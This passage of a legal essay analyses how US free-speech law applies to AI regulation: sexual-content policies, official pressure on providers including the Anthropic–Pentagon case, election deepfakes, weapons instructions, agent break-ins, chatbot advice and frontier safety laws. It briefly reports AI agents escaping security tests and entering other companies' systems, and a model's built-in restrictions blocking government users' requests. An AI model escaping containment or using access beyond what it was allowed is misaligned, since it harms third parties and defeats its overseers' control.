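| January 2026 | xAI | Restricted Grok's edits of real people into revealing clothes | An international outcry |
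| March 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved its plan for erotica | Objections inside and outside the company |

Character.AI announced its change one day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. The bill's sponsors got much of what they wanted from one large company without passing a ban that a court would probably strike down.

OpenAI's reversal is the clearest case of a private company deciding what adults can get. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "adult mode" in October 2025 and told critics that the company was not the world's moral police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). According to TechSpot, the mode was to offer written erotica to adults who had verified their age. After *Paxton*, that design carried little legal risk. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports that OpenAI missed its December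 launch date and then postponed again, saying it had more urgent upgrades to work on.

In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely put on hold its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those groups. OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products, and it closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, so both accounts may be true. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that as of September there was still no launch date and the existing limits on erotica remained.

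A company can publish a safety rule that its model does not follow. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for parents, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that the promised safeguards were not working as described. The Federal Trade Commission's first round of test purchases had found a similar problem in game shops. The shops improved because the Commission repeated the test for 12 years and published the failures. Repeat tests of chatbots also have to allow for the product changing every few weeks.

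Providers do the most to enforce restrictions on material that is illegal for everyone. OpenAI has long searched for CSAM voluntarily. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced in November 2026 a new detection tool and messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. When that filter works properly, nobody loses a lawful service and no group of customers complains.

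### How far officials may push

Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors notices listing titles it considered objectionable for people under 18, including the novel *Peyton Place*. In the notices, the commission thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. The state's main wholesaler of Bantam paperbacks received at least 35 notices and sent the listed books back to the publishers.

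In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the publishers. Justice Brennan wrote that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, so the scheme was censorship even though every distributor was technically free to refuse. The scheme was also worse than an obscenity trial in one respect, because no judge reviewed the books.

The rule also covers threats to a company that serves the speaker. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage. Both did so within days. Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit ordered the sheriff to stop, reasoning that a private citizen could have sent such a letter but that one from a sheriff, hinting at criminal liability, was a threat.

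*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) strengthened this principle. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticise the NRA freely and enforce insurance law, but she could not use that law to punish the group for its views by pressuring its insurers. To judge whether an official has coerced a company, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

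The principle is hard to enforce. The Second Circuit ended the NRA's claim for damages in 2025 because, in its view, the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable. A user whose chatbot becomes more cautious has an even weaker claim. Under *Murthy v. Missouri*, she would have to link the change to a particular official's pressure, which is difficult because companies have many reasons of their own to be cautious.

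For AI, this leaves much room for lawful pressure. In January 2026 three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores because of the undressed pictures. Their letter looks like persuasion, since the three belonged to the minority party and could not punish either company by themselves. A state attorney general who threatened to investigate a provider's billing practices unless it dropped a lawful erotica mode would be repeating what Vullo allegedly did.

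### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the most important recent dispute about official pressure, the government wanted fewer restrictions, and the subject was surveillance and weapons rather than sex. Anthropic had sold its model Claude to defence agencies since 2024 under terms that forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

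The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use a wartime production law to compel its services. On February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

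Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for the company on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government said the case concerned a contract, not speech. Lin cited *Vullo* for the point that officials can suppress speech by attacking a company's business relationships. She relied mainly on the government's own words as evidence of motive. In its memorandum justifying the label, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

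Once Anthropic had shown this, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the public criticism. Lin found that it could not. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance during that time. Just after the label was imposed, an official told the company that a deal was "very close". Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude and noted that it could still choose another supplier.

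The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other statute, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 by two votes to one. On free speech, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Katsas was persuaded by the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

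The two courts also read the facts about Claude's restrictions differently. Lin treated the limits in the military's contract as purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the terms technically. The D.C. Circuit stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem.

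Neither court doubted that a government may decline a product whose limits it dislikes. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, had argued in March that refusing a contract term may not be speech, but that the company could still win by proving a retaliatory motive. The rulings differ on motive. Lin's evidence of it is specific, and a boycott covering contractors' private business is hard to explain as caution about military software. The majority in Washington was reviewing a narrower measure under a law that gives the defence secretary wide discretion, and its conclusion is easier to defend if limited to that measure.

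Both rulings stood as of early December, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while the wider ban remained blocked. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

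The dispute suggests that other providers' usage policies have less legal protection than their public defence of those policies. A federal agency could insist on buying only models that refuse sexual requests, or only models that accept them. If it then tried to ruin a company for criticising that choice, the company could cite Lin's order, at least until a higher court overturns it.

### Obstacles that no rule removes

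**Foreign services.** A regulator can fine a company abroad but often cannot collect. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests, and the site's lawyers said it would not pay. American officials have the same trouble with foreign sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024, some of them overseas. By mid-2025 ten of the sites were offline or closed to Californians, but a new site costs little to open.

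Open-weight models are typically copied, as Civitai's files were, so enforcement works best where people look for models, pay for them or post the results.

**Blocking by state.** A provider that dislikes a state's law can withdraw a product there, as Aylo did with Pornhub, or a single feature, as xAI did, though some users get around the block. Large companies can afford to offer a different product in each state, but smaller ones may not be able to. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi, saying it lacked the staff to comply with the state's age-check law. A provider can also apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, which lets that state's legislature set the limit for people in other states who did not elect it.

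Prosecution would reach few of the unlawful pictures from a high-volume service. If a service produced 10,000 a day and a prosecutor's office could bring 50 cases a year, each over one picture, the office would reach one picture in 73,000. Requiring certificates before release, as in Britain, would be slow but conceivable for pictures alone. Grok produced an estimated 190 pictures a minute in January, and at ten seconds each, checking them would take 32 examiners working at all times. Certification would be unworkable for text, since ChatGPT alone was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025.

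Only software can check the volume of output that generative models produce, and the provider runs that software. A legislature can punish the worst users and set duties for companies, but the people who write the filters will make the daily decisions about individual answers.

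## Election fakes, dangerous instructions and chatbot advice

A provider's filters also decide whether a model will imitate a senator's voice, explain how to make a nerve agent or tell a user to stop taking a medicine. Legislators who want to make those decisions themselves have to look to cases about lies, crime and the professions. They cannot rely on obscenity law, including its looser standard for minors, which gave states most of their victories in cases about sexual content. So far, states have had the least success restricting election fakes.

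### Lies about candidates

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military, and a 2005 federal law made the lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down that law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that false statements as a category are unprotected. He reasoned that laws against fraud and perjury punish lies because of some further harm, and that the government could have countered false medal claims by publishing a database of real recipients. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, reached the same result under a less strict test and warned that prosecutions for political lies are especially open to abuse. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another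 tangible benefit.

States argue that a realistic fake is worse than a spoken lie because viewers believe they saw the event themselves. Judges have accepted that such fakes can do harm but have not excluded them from First Amendment protection.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which software imitated Kamala Harris's voice. California then banned "materially deceptive" recordings of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but he still ruled for Kohls. His main objections were these:

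- The ban covered a fake that hurt a candidate but not one that flattered her, so it discriminated by viewpoint.
- Anyone who received a fake could sue, whereas defamation law lets only the injured person do so.
- The label that the law required on parody would have filled the whole screen in many videos and would "kill the joke".
- Nobody can say in advance what will harm a campaign. The state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's video.

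California asked Mendez to weigh the law's valid uses against its invalid ones, as *Moody* requires. He answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. Under that reasoning, challengers don't have to make the comparison that has kept the Florida social media case going for years.

Mendez also described laws that might survive, such as a ban on false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. One of the state's examples came close to such a statement. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The FCC fined the consultant responsible $6 million for disguising the caller's number, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Given that verdict, Mendez seems too confident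 that existing laws already provide a remedy.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law in January 2026. The law punished people who distributed a fake in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate's prospects or change votes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), Park found that the state could instead rebut fakes or teach voters to spot them. The state's expert agreed that teaching works but said it would cost more than a ban, and the extra cost does not justify a ban under strict scrutiny.

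Park's confidence in rebuttal is questionable, because a fake released the night before an election leaves no time to answer it. But Hawaii's law applied from February to November of every even-numbered year, so the state could hardly justify it by the risk of last-minute fakes.

Montana's ban applied only in the last 60 days before an election, as KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reported, but it also lost in court. A political committee had sent out flyers with altered photographs showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun badges. The candidates complained, and a state official investigated. On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026). She held that the law discriminated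 by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The flyers were a better case for the state than Kohls's parody, since they made a false claim about what the candidates had done. They also show a gap in existing remedies, because a picture of someone holding a pride flag is unlikely to count as defamation.

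Minnesota makes it a crime to share a realistic fake shortly before an election, without the subject's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law is still in force because the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction in *Kohls v. Ellison* in February 2026, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces much of the decision. Kohls had no standing because he labels his videos as parody, so the law does not cover them. Mary Franson, a state legislator, had standing because she had reposted the Harris video without a label, but the court ruled against her because she had waited sixteen months to sue and had voted for the law herself.

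The California and Montana orders protect only the people who sued. Officials in either state could still bring a case against another satirist, though they would probably lose.

California's companion law required large platforms to remove user-reported fakes of candidates. Mendez struck it down under section 230, and the state appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Cahill (2026), the law firm for the social network X, argues in the appeal that the law interferes with platforms' editorial choices.

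None of these laws punishes the company whose model made the fake. A state that banned models from depicting candidates would find its law even harder to defend, because a fake deceives nobody until someone shares it. An unshared fake video of the governor does no harm comparable to that of a nude fake.

### Five precedents on speech that helps crime

The older cases on dangerous speech depend on what the speaker knew and intended, and on how likely the harm was.

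Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally where he spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Court applied the same principle in 2002 when it held that virtual images of children could not be banned merely because they might encourage abuse.

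*United States v. Progressive* (1979) concerned information rather than advocacy. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out from public sources and interviews how a hydrogen bomb functions, and a Wisconsin magazine planned to print his article. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a country build the weapon sooner. He blocked publication, writing that a mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on Warren's order, and the magazine published the article.

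In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual on contract killing. James Perry had followed the manual when he murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in 1993. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit held that *Brandenburg* does not protect a speaker who deliberately helps someone commit a crime, and sent the case back for trial. The publisher settled and stopped selling the book.

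Congress took a similar approach in a 1999 statute, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. It forbids teaching people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it in one. In 2020 a soldier at Fort Riley, Kansas, was sentenced to two and a half years in prison after pleading guilty to sharing bomb-making information online.

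*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) went furthest in the government's favour. American activists wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this, reasoning that even peaceful training frees a group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy. The law did not stop anyone from praising the groups independently.

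| Precedent | What the state had to show about knowledge and intent | What it had to show about likelihood | Whether a provider would meet the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* | The speaker aimed to produce lawless action | The action was imminent and likely | Almost never, since an answer to a question rarely urges anyone to act at once |
| *Progressive* | Reason to believe that the data would injure the country or help a foreign one | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Possibly, if it knew that its model gave out secret weapons data |
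| *Rice* | The publisher knew of the criminal use and intended it | A criminal used the help; the crime need not be imminent | Only if it designed or sold the model for criminals |
| Section 842(p) | Intent that a violent crime follow, or knowledge of this recipient's plan | None; the teaching completes the crime | Only if someone at the company knew about the user |
| *Holder* | Knowledge that the group was on the list or engaged in terrorism | The government's judgement that support helps terrorism, to which the Court deferred | Only if it knew who held the account |

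### What a provider knows about millions of strangers

Suppose a model has 500 million users and one in ten million wants to build a bomb. The provider can be fairly sure that about 50 such people are using its service, but it does not know who they are. Most of the tests in the table concern a particular recipient or the speaker's own purpose, so this statistical knowledge does not satisfy them.

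The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism, alleging that the companies had known for years that the group used their services. The justices unanimously ruled for the companies, holding that offering everyone the same service and failing to remove the criminals was not enough to make them liable. A model's provider would be in a somewhat weaker position, because a model composes the instructions itself, while those platforms carried messages that the group had written.

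A provider's knowledge can also change during a conversation. If a user types that he plans to attack a courthouse and the model answers his technical questions, no one at the company knows of the plan unless its software flags the conversation and an employee reads it. A provider that kept serving the account after that could face a charge under section 842(p). The statute therefore gives companies a reason not to review conversations. A legislature could correct this by requiring them to act on what their systems flag.

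Legislators could avoid the problem by basing liability on what the company knew about its model instead of what it knew about a user. A law might punish a provider that keeps running a model after learning that it gives working instructions for a chemical weapon. That would meet the knowledge requirement in *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case. But without a link to a particular crime, the law would restrict speech because of its content, and the state would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

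### Weapons and indecency compared

A law against weapons instructions has a better chance of surviving strict scrutiny than indecency laws did. Preventing mass murder is clearly a compelling interest, while the government in *Playboy* struggled to prove that leaked cable signals harmed many children.

Courts blocked the Child Online Protection Act because filters on the user's side were a less restrictive alternative. Such filters would not work for weapons instructions, because the user is the danger. Punishing the user afterwards is also a poor substitute when one successful attack could kill thousands. Restricting these instructions blocks less lawful speech than restricting sexual material. Anthropic's weapons filter rarely refused ordinary requests, and few people need working instructions for a nerve agent, while millions of adults want sexual material that is lawful for them.

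A ban on weapons instructions also applies regardless of viewpoint, treating a neo-Nazi and an animal-rights extremist alike. Justice Kagan, joined only by Justice Sotomayor, noted in her *Chiles v. Salazar* concurrence that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny of a content-based law when there is no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas. Her opinion concerned health care, but its reasoning fits a weapons rule well.

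Such a rule is weakest where the facts are already public. Warren's order in the *Progressive* case became useless once a newspaper printed the information. After a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI replied that the answers contained only publicly available information. A state defending a ban would have to show that the model gives more help than a library does. It may be able to, because a model can combine scattered facts and correct a beginner's mistakes, but a court would want measurements of that help rather than a general assertion.

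Restrictions on dangerous instructions could also burden lawful research. Vaccine developers, toxicologists, bomb-disposal instructors, historians and novelists ask questions that look like an attacker's. A rule limited to detailed, working instructions would not affect the historians and novelists. The state could exempt laboratory researchers whose identity and employer the provider has checked, though independent scientists might have trouble qualifying. *Paxton* would not justify the burden of those checks, because its reasoning depended on the state's power to keep certain material from children.

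The speaker has a stronger case when the subject is something like lock-picking or computer security, because the possible harm is smaller, many more readers have lawful purposes, and defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

### Telling and acting

A model may also carry out an attack itself. Software that explains how attackers exploit a flaw in a server produces text for a person to read. An agent that uses the flaw to enter a hospital's network has broken in, and the First Amendment protects that no more than it protects a burglary. The Third Circuit drew this distinction in *Defense Distributed*, the case on files for printing guns.

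A state can therefore ban break-ins by AI agents without the ban having to pass any free-speech test. It can even hold a company liable without proof of fault, because the concern in *Smith*, that such liability would suppress lawful speech, does not apply.

Finding someone who is legally responsible is harder. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon at a user's request even though Amazon told it to stay away. The federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without permission, and the judges concluded that the relevant person was the user, not the agent. A passage quoted on Techdirt's *9th circuit* page describes the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

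That leaves a gap when no user asked for the access. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from security tests and entered other companies' systems. Techdirt reports a general view that neither company likely violated the hacking law, partly because no human decided to break in. The student who released the Morris worm, a program that disabled much of the internet in 1988, was convicted because he intended it to enter other people's computers. Congress or a state could close the gap by making companies liable for carelessly letting an agent loose, whatever the agent wrote.

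Some of what an agent does is speech rather than conduct in this sense. If it emails 1,000 voters, people read the words, so a rule about the content of the emails is a rule about speech, whereas the commands it sends to empty a bank account are only the means of theft.

A single session can include both lawful and unlawful requests. A user might ask an agent how a security flaw works, then tell it to test the flaw on his own server, and then tell it to exploit the flaw on a stranger's. Only the last request is for a break-in, and a law could prohibit it without restricting the explanation or the lawful test. A law against explaining the flaw would also stop people from teaching others how to repair it.

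### Advice on law, medicine and therapy

Chatbot advice falls between these two, because it consists of words but a user may rely on it as she would on treatment. Colorado made a similar point about counselling when it defended its law against Kaley Chiles. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in March 2026 and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

Justice Gorsuch examined three traditions that Colorado cited. Licensing laws, he wrote, have traditionally set the qualifications for practising a profession, not the views a practitioner may express. Informed-consent rules concern what a doctor must tell a patient before a physical procedure. A malpractice suit succeeds only if the patient proves that a breach of duty injured him, whereas Colorado's law required no injury. Gorsuch added that in the 1950s, when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder,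 a state could have used Colorado's argument to silence counsellors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that treatment consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable", according to CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*. The majority did not go that far. Gorsuch treated malpractice suits as a separate matter and did not question them, and Kagan wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law on therapy would raise a harder question.

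Illinois has had such a law since August 2025. It forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law applies whatever opinion the chatbot expresses, and the state can describe it as a rule about qualifications. A challenger would answer that a therapy chatbot, like Chiles, only uses words, and that Colorado conceded unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it forbade her to give. The law also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it may not cover a general chatbot that makes no such claim.

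A state will need to do more than point out that teenagers use these products. Colorado's law protected only minors, and a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, criticises the Court for paying too little attention to that fact.

Judges have long treated advice to a particular client differently from advice to the public. In a 1985 case about an investment newsletter, Justice White described a professional as someone who personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgement on the client's behalf. A chatbot that gives a tenant advice on answering the eviction notice she has just pasted in is closer to this than a book is. But the chatbot usually has no authority to act for her, and she can ignore its advice.

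The courts have not settled how far a state may reserve legal advice to lawyers. A New York charity wanted to train volunteers to advise people sued over debts. In 2025 the Second Circuit treated the state's ban on unlicensed legal practice as content-neutral and therefore subject only to intermediate scrutiny. That ruling came before *Chiles*, and a provider would now argue that a rule against legal advice depends on what the adviser says.

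States are on safer legal ground when they punish false claims about who or what is giving the advice. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its software worked as well as a human lawyer. A 2025 California law forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence. Neither the FTC's action nor the California law needs a new exception to the First Amendment, because companies have no right to deceive customers about what they are selling.

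Suits for injuries caused by bad advice are less certain. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms, because publishers have no duty to check the facts in the books they sell. That reason applies less clearly to a chatbot provider, whose own system writes an answer to one person's question. The injured user would still have to prove that the company was careless and that the answer caused the harm. *Chiles* suggests that such suits are compatible with free speech because they require this demanding proof, so a state that wants to protect users from bad medical advice has more room to let them sue than to forbid the advice.

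## Testing, audit and disclosure rules for AI developers

A ban on break-ins by AI agents raises no free-speech problem, because it regulates what the software does. Legislators can also try regulating the conduct of the company that builds the model, by requiring it to test the model, guard the files against theft, report accidents, publish a safety plan, admit an outside auditor, or wait for approval before release. These rules need not forbid any particular answer, so most of them fall outside the cases on indecent speech. But requiring a company to publish a plan compels it to speak, and requiring approval before release may stop speech before it starts.

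### The rules as they stand

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

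New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must register and publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

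Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines under the state's RAISE Act as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that hid three incidents could therefore owe up to $7 million, or 1.4 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027.

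The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. On December 3 the White House announced dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists:

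- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The accord is voluntary, so it raises no First Amendment question unless officials punish a company for leaving it. The controls it describes are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", so they concern agents' actions rather than their written output.

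### Tests and security

Publishers have to obey fire codes and tax laws like everyone else. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a New York county wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because a deputy had seen customers having sex and soliciting prostitution there. The Supreme Court held that the closure needed no First Amendment review because the prostitution law had nothing to do with books.

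A rule that developers must protect model weights from theft fits *Arcara* well. It would apply equally to a model that writes sermons and one that writes pornography, and a court should uphold it if it has any reasonable basis. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities is nearly as likely to be upheld if the law lets the company decide what to do with the results. Barthold's argument that choosing guardrails is an editorial act has little force against such a duty, because testing doesn't change those choices. It has more force against a law that requires particular guardrails.

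A company could also object that the state has singled it out. Minnesota once taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used, and exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of publishers paid. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total in 1974. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983, because a government that can burden a few large publishers can use that power to deter them from criticising it. The frontier laws also apply to a few large companies, some of which publicly criticise the governments that regulate them.

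A state can defend thresholds based on training compute and company revenue without reference to anyone's opinions. It can argue that the most heavily trained models are the most likely to be dangerous, and that rich companies can best afford the paperwork. In 1994 the Supreme Court accepted special rules for cable companies because the cable business had special features. The argument for the thresholds would weaken if much smaller models became equally dangerous.

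### What the state may make a company state

Three Supreme Court decisions govern laws that make businesses publish information.

*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) set the test for restricting truthful advertising. New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from promoting the use of electricity. The Supreme Court required a substantial government interest, a rule that directly advances it, and a restriction no more extensive than necessary. Saving energy was a substantial interest, but the ban failed because it also covered advertisements for efficient devices such as heat pumps.

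*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a more lenient test for rules that require advertisers to add information. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised his services to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might owe court costs, and the Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that an advertiser loses little by telling customers a relevant fact.

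*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) showed how a disclosure rule can fail. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court blocked the rule by five votes to four because the notice did not concern the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a notice for unlicensed centres, which would have had to add 29 words in as many as 13 languages even to an advertisement that said only "Choose Life". But the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about products.

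Lower courts disagree about which disclosures *Zauderer* covers. Some judges apply it to any factual disclosure about a product, while a minority would limit it to disclosures that correct deception, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). Ninth Circuit panels have blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works.

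The companion-chatbot reminders in New York and California should pass under *Zauderer*, because it is a plain fact that the user is not talking to a person. A compulsory label stating that a model could help end civilisation would almost certainly fail.

### Warnings and records for sexual material

The Texas law challenged in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also required pornographic sites to post health warnings, including one stating that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development". In 2024 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the age checks but kept the warnings blocked, because the claims were too contested to count as the factual disclosures that states can require under *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court later ruled for Texas on the age checks and left the ruling on the warnings in place.

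Since 1988, a federal statute has required people who make sexually explicit pictures of real performers to check each performer's identity document, keep records, and label every copy with where the records are kept. Violators can face five years in prison. The statute was meant to keep children out of pornography, and it did not ban any pictures of adults.

The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the scheme in 1994, and the Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge from a magazine for swingers in 2009. The Third Circuit, however, held in 2015 that officials could not inspect the records without a warrant. A year later it applied strict scrutiny because the duties covered only sexual images. In 2020 it ruled that the age-check, record-keeping and labelling duties were unconstitutional as applied to the producers who had sued, but left the statute in force for others. The producers had objected, among other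 things, to keeping records on performers whom nobody could mistake for children.

The government could argue today that *Paxton* requires only intermediate scrutiny, since the records also help enforce a ban on unprotected material. Even so, a state that required safety logs only from companies whose models write erotica would invite the same legal dispute, which it would avoid by requiring logs for all frontier models.

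### *X Corp.* and the training-data law

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report regularly to the attorney general on how they moderated posts, including whether they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked those reports. The judges suggested that the state could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies, but said it could not make the company take positions on subjects the state had picked because they were politically contentious. California later agreed not to enforce the blocked part of the law.

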